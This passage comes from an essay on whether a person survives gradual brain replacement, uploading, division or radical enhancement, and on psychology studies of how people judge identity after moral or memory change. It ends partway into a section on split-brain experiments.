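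The argument is less secure for people. The third premise gives only a necessary condition for survival, so it can show that Mara dies in instant replacement but not that she survives gradual replacement. To show that she survives, Weber also needs a continuing, working brain to be sufficient. Many philosophers who hold a psychological view would agree, because they think the links between a person's earlier and later mental states must run through the same brain. Others allow the links to have any cause. In the master-switch case, the devices learned their behaviour from Mara's neurons, so her earlier states helped cause the later ones by a route partly outside her brain. Philosophers who allow any cause can agree with Weber about cars and still think that Mara survives.

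How fast replacement can safely go also depends on how long a brain takes to incorporate a new part, which nobody knows. If a circuit needs three months, Dave's surgeons, who replace 1% a month, keep about 97% of his brain made up of incorporated parts. If it needs three seconds, they could replace 1% a second, finish in under two minutes and keep the same share. Weber thinks that a silicon neuron joins the brain by taking an active part in how it works, which might not take long. If it doesn't, only extremely fast replacement would be dangerous. He also needs a test for incorporation that doesn't assume the old brain still exists. He accepts that at some speeds it would be indeterminate whether the person survives, but points out that anyone who distinguishes a repaired car from a new one has the same problem.

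Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, rejects the comparison between gradual replacement and scanning for a different reason. Replacing the parts of a brain inside a skull sends nothing to another place, just as replacing the parts of a sheet of paper, however quickly, doesn't fax it. So even if Mara survived instant replacement inside her own head, we would need a further argument to show that she could survive as a copy across the room. Wiley and Koene intend their spectrum of distances to be that argument, but it works only if no distance matters.

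### Copies of a pattern

People who expect to survive a scan often think of a person as a pattern. Schneider, writing in Nautilus, calls this view patternism. It holds that the essential thing about a person is the computation their brain carries out, including perception, attention, reasoning and memory, and that the person continues wherever the same computation does. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which remains even though the water changes all the time.

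Schneider's objection uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up as the android, but he climbs out of the scanner in his old body, still ill, and the android takes over his possessions and legal identity. Both have Jake's pattern, but two people cannot both be Jake, so having the pattern is not enough to be him.

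Something similar happens in nature. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, about 1 in 200 early embryos splits into identical twins, and neither twin is numerically identical to the original embryo.

A patternist could answer that a person is like a novel. Goldwater points out that a novel survives if any copy does, because it is an abstract object that can have many instances, whereas a painting does not survive as a reproduction. If people were like novels, Jake and the android would be two instances of one person and the objection would fail. Goldwater thinks that a mind could be uploaded only if people were like novels, but the leading theories of identity all treat people as particular things, like paintings. The comparison would also do little to console somebody who fears death, since the Jake on the moon will still die of his tumour even though another instance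 of Jake is well. Wiley and Koene also compare minds to books, but they say that a copied mind splits into branches with equal claims to the original's identity.

Schneider considers adding to patternism the condition that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who walks out of the scanner and flies to the moon meets this condition, but the android doesn't. She concludes that the condition would rule out surviving any kind of uploading. But a brain that surgeons rebuild piece by piece inside a skull also follows a continuous path, so Jake's story gives Mara no reason to fear gradual replacement.

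Gradual replacement could also leave two women with a claim to be Mara. Suppose the clinic keeps alive every neuron it removes from her, and finally reassembles her old brain in another body. One woman would have all of Mara's original brain tissue, and the other would have been living Mara's life throughout. Weber's account favours the second woman, because her brain kept causing its own later states. Someone who thinks a person is the matter of their brain would say the first woman is Mara.

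Upgrades are also a problem for patternism, even if nobody makes a copy. An upgrade changes the computation, so a patternist faces the heap paradox again and has to say how much a pattern can change before it becomes a different one.

### The living organism

The philosopher Eric Olson defends the biological view, which holds that Mara is a living organism. Weber explains that on the standard version of this view, an organism does not need its brain to survive. Mara could therefore survive gradual replacement, because the surgeons leave the rest of her body alive, but she would not survive a scan that destroyed her whole body.

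The same reasoning seems to apply if her brain is replaced instantly inside her head, as long as the artificial brain keeps her body alive. If so, the speed of the operation matters much less than whether she keeps her living body. If she later moved her circuits into a robot, she would cease to exist then, even if her thoughts continued without a pause.

Many people find that hard to believe. Weber describes a case in which surgeons remove and destroy every part of somebody's body except the brain, which they keep working normally. The person's mental life goes on, and the person seems to survive too. For reasons like this, Thomas Nagel concluded that his brain was the only part of him whose destruction he could not possibly survive. Some defenders of the biological view reply that the organism itself survives as long as its brain does, because the brain sustains the capacities distinctive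 of its kind. On that version, it matters again whether Mara's artificial brain is her old brain with new parts, and Weber's argument about immanent causation becomes relevant.

Weber takes much of his account of immanent causation from Olson. In 2017, Olson doubted that anyone thought people could survive gradual uploading but not uploading all at once.

### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed 931 professional philosophers in 2009. Chalmers reports that 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. The survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter, but not about uploading. 38% favoured calling teletransportation survival and 31% favoured calling it death. The answers depended heavily on people's theories of identity.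 Among supporters of a psychological view, 67% chose survival and 22% chose death, compared with 12% and 70% among supporters of a biological view.

In 2020, PhilPapers asked philosophers directly about uploading, described as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation. Of the about 1,000 who answered, 54.2% chose death, 27.5% chose survival, and the rest gave other answers. Opinion on the teletransporter was more evenly divided, with 40.1% choosing death and 35.2% survival. On the general question of personal identity, 43.7% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view and 14.9% a further-fact view. Comparing these results with those from 2009 does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the 2020 survey covered a wider group of philosophers and these percentages leave out people who skipped the question.

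The majority for death is weaker evidence about Mara than it looks. The question did not specify speed, so the answers don't separate philosophers who distrust every kind of uploading from those who distrust only scan-and-copy. It also did not specify that the emulation would be conscious. In the survey's question about which kinds of beings are conscious, only 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems would be, and 26.8% rejected it. Some who answered "death" may have meant that nobody would wake up, rather than that somebody else would wake up in the patient's place.

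## Whether survival or continuity of values is what matters

Chalmers thought the best way to defend scanning was to say that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. This would not comfort Dave if he wants to be one of the people who wake up. Parfit argued that it should comfort him, using an imagined operation he took from the philosopher David Wiggins.

### Dividing one person into two

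Parfit supposes that he is an identical triplet. His body is dying, and so are his two brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Both men wake up with his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit assumes that each half of his brain can do everything the whole could, which may be false. He also admits that surgeons will probably never manage to divide the lower brain without damaging it, but he considers this a technical obstacle that doesn't affect the argument. Mara would hardly face this obstacle, because a clinic could copy her circuits.

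In Derek Parfit's thought experiment, the two halves of a man's brain are transplanted into different bodies, and both transplants succeed. People have survived the loss of half their brain, so the man would presumably survive if one transplant succeeded and the surgeons destroyed the other half. It is hard to see how the success of the second transplant could kill him. But he can't be just one of the two resulting men, since they have equal claims. He also can't be both, unless two men who might one day play tennis as strangers are one person playing against himself. Parfit concludes that the best description is that the original man is neither of them.

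Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, summarised the argument in two premises:

1. He would not be identical to each of the two resulting people.
2. His relation to each of them would contain what matters.

It follows that identity cannot be what matters. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which Parfit supports by varying the case. Suppose one half of his brain has been transplanted into his brother Jack, and the other half is accidentally destroyed before it can be transplanted. Parfit then survives as the person in Jack's body. If the second transplant also succeeds, he is neither of the two resulting people. Yet his relation to the person in Jack's body is the same either way, and it is hard to believe that anything important to him depends on whether the other transplant succeeds. He compares someone who dreads division as a kind of death to someone who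 refuses a drug that would double the rest of their life, except that after division the extra years are lived at the same time.

Derek Parfit calls what matters relation R, which is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. He writes personal identity as PI = R + U, where U means that R holds between the original person and only one later person. If R also holds with a second later person, U is lost but the original R is unchanged, so he thinks U can make only a small difference. He imagines dividing into two men. If both wanted to write the same book, they would get in each other's way, and the woman he loves could not give both of them her full attention. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, while a single man would have had to choose.

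He also thinks any cause will do. In his view, people value the brain because it carries their memories and character, so an exact duplicate would serve just as well. He compares this to artificial eyes that give a blind person the same visual experiences as natural ones. If he is right, the dispute about fast and slow replacement matters much less, because Mara would still have everything she had reason to want even if Weber is correct that instant replacement destroys her brain.

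### Replies in defence of identity

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) examines several attempts to show that identity matters after all. The philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks that Parfit reasoned in the wrong direction. In his example, someone loves cubes but has no interest in six-sided solids with square faces. When she learns that cubes are such solids, she should start to value the solids, not stop loving cubes. Similarly, if identity turns out to be continuity without branching, people should value that kind of continuity. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably lose interest on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

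The amethyst example fits people who care about their future because they believe in something like a soul. It may not fit everyone else, since plenty of people who think they are just organisms are as anxious about tomorrow's surgery as anybody. But Sosa still has to accept that two successful transplants are far worse than one, which few people would find believable.

Mark Johnston makes a more modest reply. He agrees that someone about to divide could reasonably care about both resulting people as they would about themselves, but he treats this as a sensible extension of self-concern to a bizarre case and says that identity still matters in ordinary life. This may be enough for people who will never divide. Weir points out that it is of little use to transhumanists, who want people to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence through technology, because their proposals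 involve these bizarre cases.

David Lewis tried to hold that both personal survival and psychological continuity matter. He said that when an operation seems to split one person into two, it separates two people who had shared a body all along. Parfit denied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that this could work. In Weir's version of the objection, technicians upload somebody to two computers and later destroy the second. On Lewis's theory, the person on the second computer dies, although someone psychologically continuous with that person's earlier self lives on in the first. So each of the two people who share a body before the upload has to choose between wanting to survive personally and wanting a continuous successor. Lewis conceded that on his theory only the desire for a continuous successor is rational in such cases.

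Someone who believes that identity is a deep further fact can reject Parfit's second premise. On this view, one of the two transplant patients may have the original soul, even if nobody can ever find out which. Parfit admitted that he still had some of the feeling behind this view, and wrote that if he were about to enter a teletransporter, he might be tempted to pay more to travel by spaceship instead.

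In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) think that people considering radical enhancement should take such doubts seriously. If an enhancement removes a property essential to someone, they say, knowingly accepting it amounts to suicide, however intelligent the result. Since philosophers disagree about which properties are essential, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements explain the controversy to customers. But this advice assumes that identity is what matters. A customer who agreed with Parfit would also want to know how much of relation R would remain.

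### A hundred upgrades

Augmentation can preserve psychological continuity, one part of relation R, while greatly reducing the other part, connectedness. Parfit counts a person as strongly connected from one day to the next if they keep at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone keeps over a day. Each of the 40 upgrades imagined earlier would pass this test, although together they left Mara with only about 13% of her original links. Smaller changes only delay the loss. If she had 100 upgrades that each kept 98% of her links, she would fall below half at the 35th and end with about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰).

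This calculation assumes that the upgrades are independent, so a link that has survived many of them is as likely to be lost in the next as any other. If all 100 upgrades altered the same small system, such as the one she uses for arithmetic, she could keep as much as 98% of her original links. If each upgrade removed a different 2% of the originals, none would be left after 50. A clinic that promised "98% retention" for every operation would therefore tell her very little about how many of her original links would remain at the end. To measure that, it would have to compare her with how she was before the first upgrade.

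By Chalmers's test of continuity from stage to stage, Mara could survive all this even with a completely new cognitive architecture. Parfit could agree, but he denies that continuity is all that matters. Suppose that in two days he would remember only tomorrow's events. His memories would still form an unbroken chain, but most people would deeply regret such a loss. Parfit wants his life to have more unity than continuity guarantees, since he could also stop loving everyone he now loves, or give up every aim he now has, without any break in continuity.

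He imagines people whose bodies last forever but whose memories and plans fade over about 500 years. One of them might say, "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", without remembering it or having anything in common with the explorer. He suggests that they use "I" only for the parts of their lives they are strongly connected to, and call the rest past selves. Mara might find this useful after her hundredth upgrade.

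Losing links can also be an improvement. Parfit would be glad if hypnosis rid him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life. So on his view, the value of a person's relation to a later self depends both on how many links remain and on what the person thinks of the later self's features. The 13% figure measures only how many links remain. Those links could include Mara's devotion to her brother, or they could be mostly her taste in music and her fear of dogs.

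Parfit makes the same point about two people who fuse into one, the closest of his cases to a merger with an AI. In his example, someone who lives for socialism and Wagner's music fuses with a conservative who hates Wagner. If their opposing desires are equally strong, the desires cancel out, leaving a "tone-deaf floating voter". For the socialist this may be nearly as bad as death, even though the fused person has many of his memories. But fusing with someone whose differences he admired might be better than ordinary survival.

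### When the person and the values come apart

Since Mara and her values can each persist without the other, there are four possible outcomes. The table gives a case for each.

| | Mara's values persist | Mara's values do not persist |
|---|---|---|
| Mara persists | Surgeons install exact duplicates of her old circuits, and she is as devoted to her brother as ever. | An upgrade leaves her memories intact, but she no longer cares what happens to her brother. |
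| Mara does not persist | She dies, and an AI that she trained to share her priorities looks after him. | She dies, and an AI with quite different priorities takes over her affairs. |

Few people would regard the case with the duplicate circuits as a loss. The exceptions are mainly people who think Mara is the living matter of her brain, and they would say that she did not persist in the first place.

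When Mara survives but stops caring about her brother, he has lost something. The earlier Mara would have agreed, though the later Mara might not. Someone who wants only to stay alive could be satisfied with this outcome. Parfit gives one reason to doubt that survival is enough. He writes that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. Surveys suggest that many people also give moral character great weight when they judge whether someone is still the same person. Parfit thinks the wife of his Russian socialist might reasonably feel that the young man she married has, in a sense, ceased to exist, and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from a promise she made to that young man.

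If only Mara's values persist, she might accept that if her main concern is that somebody looks after her brother well. If she wants to be the one who does it, the AI is a poor substitute. Weir sees no appeal in leaving behind digital replicas that are not really him, and says he would prefer to live on by having children and writing philosophy. Parfit, by contrast, found that after he stopped believing that identity was a deep further fact, his death seemed less bad because later people would remember him or act on his advice. Mara's brother may see it differently from either of them. Parfit thought that love is for a particular individual, partly because of a shared history, and an AI with Mara's values would not have grown up with her brother.

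Almost everyone would see it as a loss if neither Mara nor her values persisted. Turner and Schneider suggest that someone who doesn't believe in a self could decide by how much happiness future beings would have. Someone who decides this way might be an exception, and might welcome a happier stranger in Mara's place.

After enough upgrades, Parfit might say that "Which row of the table does Mara belong in?" is an empty question. He could still ask how strongly the woman with the new circuits is connected to the original Mara, and whether the original Mara would have liked what she became.

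### Whether to become posthuman

Transhumanists call someone "posthuman" if they are so enhanced that they are no longer clearly human by present standards. Many present becoming posthuman as something people alive today could personally look forward to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote "Letter from Utopia" in the voice of the reader's possible future self, and elsewhere argued that enhancement is urgent because 150,000 people die every day without access to it. Kurzweil expects posthumans to be funnier, sexier and "more godlike".

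Weir argues that this case for becoming posthuman is incoherent:

1. The usual reason for wanting to become posthuman is that one will personally escape death and enjoy a far better life.
2. This is a good reason only if one's own future existence matters a great deal.
3. If Parfit is right, it matters that much only if identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity.
4. The usual reason for thinking that people could survive the change is that identity consists in such continuity.

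Transhumanists therefore need identity to be a further fact to explain why the change is desirable, but not to explain why it is possible.

One response is to accept that identity is a further fact and find another reason to think that people would survive. Chalmers's argument about replacing Dave's brain 1% at a time might seem to provide one. Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would do the work of the old tissue, but if identity is a further fact, we can't simply assume that keeping the function keeps the person. Weir thinks that people who hold this view should change themselves as little as possible, because they have no way of tracking a soul.

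Transhumanists could also stop promising personal survival. Bostrom has written that preserving personal identity "is not everything" and that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves survived and flourished. Weir replies that this will appeal to far fewer people. He adds that anyone who values continuity with their present self should prefer enhancements that preserve as much of it as possible, which would rule out the radical changes that transhumanists want.

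The dilemma is a fair criticism of transhumanists who call death a tragedy and then rely on Parfit to show that an upload would survive. It is less damaging to someone who accepts Parfit's view consistently, because on that view ordinary survival also contains nothing deeper than relation R. They would have the same kind of reason to replace a failing brain as to take heart medicine, even if both reasons were weaker than most people suppose. Weir's preference for small changes doesn't follow from Parfit's view either, since Parfit would happily give up links to features he dislikes. But Parfit would gain much less from an upgrade that replaced the things he loves.

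The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement for a reason that would apply even if everyone survived it. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defines radical enhancement as improving significant human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. He accepts more moderate improvements. He argues that some experiences and ways of living have value for members of one species but not another. Posthumans might find their own lives very satisfying, but that would not make those lives a good exchange for the human relationships and achievements that people now value.

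Agar's argument would protect things like Mara's slow conversations with her brother. If she came to think thousands of times faster than he does, she might find it hard to share a meal with him. A transhumanist could reply that children also lose many pleasures when they grow up, and few adults wish they had stayed children. That reply is good if posthumans would keep their human attachments and add new ones, as most adults go on loving their parents, but much weaker if those attachments would disappear. Which happens would depend on the upgrade. Agar's objection is therefore strongest against enhancements that would make human company uninteresting, and gives less reason to refuse a better memory.

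### Who "we" are when people talk about extinction

The same disagreement arises about humanity as a whole. If artificial successors replaced every living human, some people would call it extinction and others the next stage of our history. Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that who is right depends on what kind of thing we are, which writers on existential risk seldom specify.

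If we are organisms, a machine cannot be one of us, whatever it remembers or values. Sauchelli considers widening "us" to include later biological species that are suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, since many people would not mourn if our descendants evolved into a new species that still spoke our languages and enjoyed our art. But even on this wider definition, humanity would go extinct if an environmental disaster forced people to replace everything except their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with artificial material. These people may still be able to talk to one another about the disaster, and Sauchelli suspects that many of those who worry about extinction would not consider them extinct.

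If we are minds, being replaced by AI would not necessarily mean extinction. If functionalism is true, a conscious AI with the right psychological continuity might be one of us. The view that we are minds also adds ways we could disappear. If memory is essential to our survival, an event that cut everyone's links to their past could wipe us out even if it left billions of healthy bodies.

On either view, sharing our values is not enough to make an AI one of us. An AI civilisation could prize justice and music and still contain none of us, just as Mara's AI carer would not be Mara. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. By that definition, the death of every human might not be an existential catastrophe if such a civilisation survived. The philosopher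 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", because people may care that beings with human bodies continue. Sauchelli is not persuaded that this physical kinship should matter so much. He still doubts that current AI systems could be some of us, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

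## How people judge whether a changed person is still the same

Parfit thought that the wife of the Russian in his thought experiment might reasonably feel that the young man she married had ceased to exist. Psychologists have since asked thousands of people to make similar judgments about imaginary patients or their own relatives. The best-known results support the essential moral self hypothesis, which holds that people treat moral traits as the most important part of who somebody is, ahead of memory. Critics mostly accept the results but doubt that they concern numerical identity (being one and the same individual) rather than qualitative identity (being alike).

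### Losing a conscience and losing memories

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who injures his head in a car crash and has the damaged parts of his brain replaced with stored tissue. In one version, he thinks and acts as before. In each of the others, he loses either the ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories of his own life, or his moral conscience. Participants rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if Jim was unchanged, 2.7 if he could not recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience. Only the loss of his conscience moved the average past the neutral point of 4.

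In a second experiment, 209 people rated how much a pill would change somebody if it removed a single trait. They put the change at 61% on average for moral traits, 52% for personality traits such as shyness, and 39% for memories. Ratings for memories varied widely, with 53% for losing cherished memories of time with one's parents and 22% for losing memories of commuting. Participants rated losing the ability to recognise loved ones at 69% and losing the ability to recognise celebrities at 19%. Strohminger and Nichols think people value memory largely because it connects a person to others.

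Two experiments about souls and reincarnation gave similar results. In the last experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter his "true self". Becoming cruel scored 71%, while planning ahead better scored 39%, remembering experiences more vividly 38%, and multitasking better 32%. If people judged Mara the same way, they would think a sharper memory altered her true self much less than an upgrade that made her cruel. But participants were rating changes that could come with age, and they might have been more troubled by a friend who thought a thousand times faster.

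### Families of people with dementia

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real patients by asking 248 relatives and friends about them, whom they found through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless and unfeeling, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement and so served as a comparison.

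Participants answered four questions about identity: whether they still felt they knew who the patient was, how deep the changes went, how far the patient was "still the same person underneath", and whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. They also rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. Strohminger and Nichols measured moral change using the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, and personality change using the 15 least related, such as creativity and humour.

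On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for "the same person underneath" was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Participants reported similar difficulties with daily life in all three groups, so the severity of the illness does not explain the differences.

A statistical model then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted perceived identity change, with the others held constant. Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, meaning that if one patient's moral change was one standard deviation greater than another's, the model predicted a perceived identity change 0.73 standard deviations greater. Aphasia, the loss of language, had a small effect of 0.15. Amnesia and personality change had no measurable effect.

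Memory may still matter despite this result. The model used 15 ratings to measure moral change but only one to measure amnesia, and a single imprecise rating can hide a real effect. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately and combined five ratings of memory, the coefficient for amnesia was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral traits. The amnesia result was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but a study of 114 patients could easily miss a moderate effect.

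The study also has limits. The participants were volunteers from support groups, 85% of them women, and most described a spouse or partner. They had to remember what the patient had been like before symptoms appeared, on average eight years earlier. Each participant supplied both the trait ratings and the identity ratings, so a wife who felt that her husband was gone might have rated him as less loyal for that reason. Perceived identity change statistically accounted for the link between moral change and damaged relationships. The reverse explanation, that a failing relationship makes the patient seem like someone else, fitted the data less well, but a single survey cannot establish which came first.

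Strohminger and Nichols did not ask the patients themselves, partly because people with dementia are often unaware of their illness. They suggest that people may give more weight to competence when they judge themselves. If so, Mara might feel more like herself than ever after an upgrade that made her seem like a stranger to her brother. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) cites some evidence against this difference, from experiments in which moral change mattered most whether people were thinking of themselves, a friend or a stranger.

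### Changes for better and for worse

Whether people think someone is still the same person seems to depend on whether he became better or worse, not only on how much he changed. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested this with two versions of Gage's accident, one in which a kind man becomes cruel and one in which a cruel man becomes kind. The 140 participants rated their agreement with two characters on a scale from 1, for full agreement with Art, who thinks that one person has changed, to 7, for full agreement with Bart, who thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists. The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

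Tobia found the same pattern with Parfit's Russian. The average rating was 3.63 when the young socialist later wanted to keep his land, and 2.85 in a reversed story where a young opponent of socialism later wanted to give his land away. In all four cases the average was on Art's side of the midpoint. Moral decline made people less confident that someone was the same person, but it did not convince most of them that he had died.

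The effect might also apply to enhancement. Tobia discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, highly intelligent. One commentator thought the surgery brought out Charlie's real identity, and another described his decline as a "moment of death", although he ends up much as he began. People might accept that a more intelligent Mara is still Mara, and then feel they had lost her if the clinic removed the upgrade.

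### Whether people mean that the person has gone

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, objected that many of these experiments measure similarity rather than personal identity. If Jim loses his conscience, he becomes very unlike his old self, but he still owes his old debts and his passport is still valid.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues replied in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* that similarity cannot explain Tobia's results, since a kind man who becomes cruel changes as much as a cruel man who becomes kind. They argue that people believe everyone has a morally good "true self", and so see moral improvement as revealing that self and moral decline as destroying it. They think that relatives mean what they say when they describe a patient as gone, and that passports concern only legal identity.

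Starmans and Bloom argue in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* that kindness can be the most important thing about a person without being something that person needs in order to exist. They accept that people believe in a true self that is good. Becoming kind seems like a smaller change than becoming unkind, they say, because people think the kindness was there all along.

Taken literally, the reply by De Freitas and colleagues also has an awkward consequence. Suppose an upgrade makes Mara cruel and her doctors later restore her kindness. If moral decline ends a person and improvement preserves one, the cruel woman is not Mara, and the restored woman is the same person as the cruel one. So the restored woman cannot be Mara either, even with all of Mara's memories and affections.

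In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested what people meant by their judgments of sameness by having them count the people in a story. They gave 301 participants Tobia's story of Phineas, adding a line saying that he grew up in Brooklyn, and analysed 268 responses. Agreement with Bart again depended on the direction of change, averaging 3.32 for decline and 2.65 for improvement. But when asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors, 92.0% said one in the decline version and 93.1% said one in the improvement version.

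Participants also agreed strongly that the man after the accident had originally had the opposite character and that the accident had changed him. Someone who thought a new person had taken over the body should have rejected that description, so the participants' agreement is evidence against the objection that they simply counted bodies.

In a second experiment, Schwenkler and colleagues reworded the story of Jim so that it no longer implied that the patient was the man who had been injured. For example, they wrote that the patient "has no memories" instead of saying he had lost them. They analysed the answers of 171 people.

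| Jim after the operation | "He is still Jim" in 2014 (7 = disagree) | "He is still Jim" in the new study (7 = disagree) | Counted one person in the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86.0% |
| No memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 90.9% |
| No moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93.2% |

Participants were less willing to call the patient "still Jim" if he had lost either his memories or his conscience, but neither loss significantly changed how many people they counted. The difference between the effects of the two losses was smaller than in 2014 and not statistically significant.

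Strohminger and Nichols themselves later produced similar evidence with the philosopher Vilius Dranseika. To find out which kind of sameness people had in mind, they used a task in Lithuanian, which has a separate expression for each: *tas pats* can mean the same individual, and *toks pats* means the same in kind. According to INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, they found that people consider a morally altered person "qualitatively transformed, but numerically intact".

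Everett and colleagues tried to answer the objection by asking about duties. They told 290 people that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's. When the swap caused no psychological change, 18% said neither patient was their loved one. This rose to 32% if both patients had lost their memories and 40% if both had lost their consciences. Participants were also more likely to say they would save neither patient if both had lost their consciences. Everett and colleagues argue that people would not change their minds about their duties if they were judging only similarity.

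People can think they owe less to someone who has become cruel without thinking that he is someone else. Rights and duties also do not always follow individual identity. Protzko et al. (2023) asked who could use Jane's gym membership after Jane and Anne exchanged brains. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) reports that the most common answer was that both women could, although they can't both be Jane.

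### Implants, uploads and copies

De Freitas and Rips also describe an experiment that is closer to gradual replacement. Participants read about Tom, who has brain damage and receives brain tissue from a dead donor. Most agreed that his identity had changed if all his brain tissue came from the donor, but not if 75% did. This may help explain why replacing a small part of a brain seems harmless, though Mara's duplicate circuits would copy her own neurons, not a stranger's.

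De Freitas and Rips also asked people to imagine being duplicated. Participants were more likely to identify with the copy if the original had died, and they switched back if the original was revived. This resembles the view that Dave survives a scan as whoever is most closely related to him afterwards. In an earlier study of a man beamed to two planets at once, 70% of participants said he was both resulting men. De Freitas and Rips found that fewer people give such answers after considering practical questions, such as whether both copies may share a bedroom with the original's spouse.

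Most survey respondents do not seem to share the doubts about uploading that many philosophers expressed in 2020. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* reports that participants in experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues did not regard a scientist who lost his body by uploading his mind as dying or committing suicide. But the experiments mainly measured moral approval, which differs from judging that the scientist had survived.

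Recent work on technology has rarely measured directly whether people think a changed person is still the same. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) did ask people who work on preserving the dying whether emulating a brain could count as genuine revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, also be enthusiastic, so its testimony could not settle the question. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) gave Germans stories about brain-computer interfaces and asked whether using them was moral and whether people would want to, but not whether the user would remain the same person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) proposes an experiment on AI imitations of particular people to test whether changes in disposition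 or gaps in memory are more likely to make others say "this is not the same person".

There is also little quantitative data on real patients with implants. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 publications, of which 65 are reviews or opinion pieces, 10 are interview studies and only 2 contain quantitative data. According to a review cited in *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, the evidence is too weak to attribute personality changes to implants, because the disease, medication or surroundings may matter more. A study of Mara's family would need to separate these causes, ideally by questioning the same relatives before the operation and periodically afterwards.

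### What these judgments show about identity

Philosophers often use reactions to imaginary cases as evidence about what identity is. Tobia says that if becoming better or worse is irrelevant to identity, his findings give a reason to distrust people's reactions to cases like Gage's, but if it is relevant, those reactions may reveal part of what identity is. The counting experiments make the second possibility much less likely, because once the question was clearly about individuals, people's answers no longer depended on whether the person had become better or worse.

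*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* also suggests that people think it takes very little for someone to survive as the same person. Its experiments used cases in which doctors move somebody's brain to a new body or erase its memories and character. The answers were consistent across the cases, and this minimal view of survival explained them best. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because Mara could be a soul or an organism whatever people say in a survey.

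Conventionalists hold that people's attitudes or practices help determine who survives, and Register, in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, argues that our concept of the self partly determines what the self is. On such views, surveys could provide evidence about identity itself, provided they asked about the right kind of sameness. Existing surveys would then support the view that Mara would survive an upgrade even if it made her cruel, since about nine in ten people who read about such a change still counted one person.

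## What split brains and conjoined twins show about joined minds

The people in those surveys read about one patient with one brain, and most of them counted one person. It is harder to say how many minds a hybrid agent has, because Mara's living brain and the AI in her movement and speech implant are two processing systems that both keep working after surgeons connect them. The AI might be a tool she uses, a second mind sharing her body, or part of a single mind with her brain. Nobody has joined a brain to an AI closely enough to find out, but surgeons have separated the two halves of some patients' brains, and one pair of twins grew up with a bridge of tissue between their brains.

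### Testing half a brain at a time

The corpus callosum is a band of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that links the brain's two hemispheres. Seizures can spread across it, so surgeons sometimes cut it as a last resort in severe epilepsy. Patients seemed remarkably normal afterwards, which puzzled Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech. *A little history goes a long way* describes how he first studied cats and monkeys, training them through one eye and hemisphere and then testing the other.

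In the 1960s, Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients. Each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the visual field and mainly feels and controls the opposite hand, so a researcher can give information to one hemisphere alone. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives the example of a patient who, with her eyes closed, can name a comb in her right hand but not in her left. If someone tells her to use the object in her left hand, she combs her hair.

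Gazzaniga's best-known trial went like this:

1. The patient saw a chicken claw on the right, which only his left hemisphere received, and a snowy scene on the left, which only his right hemisphere received.
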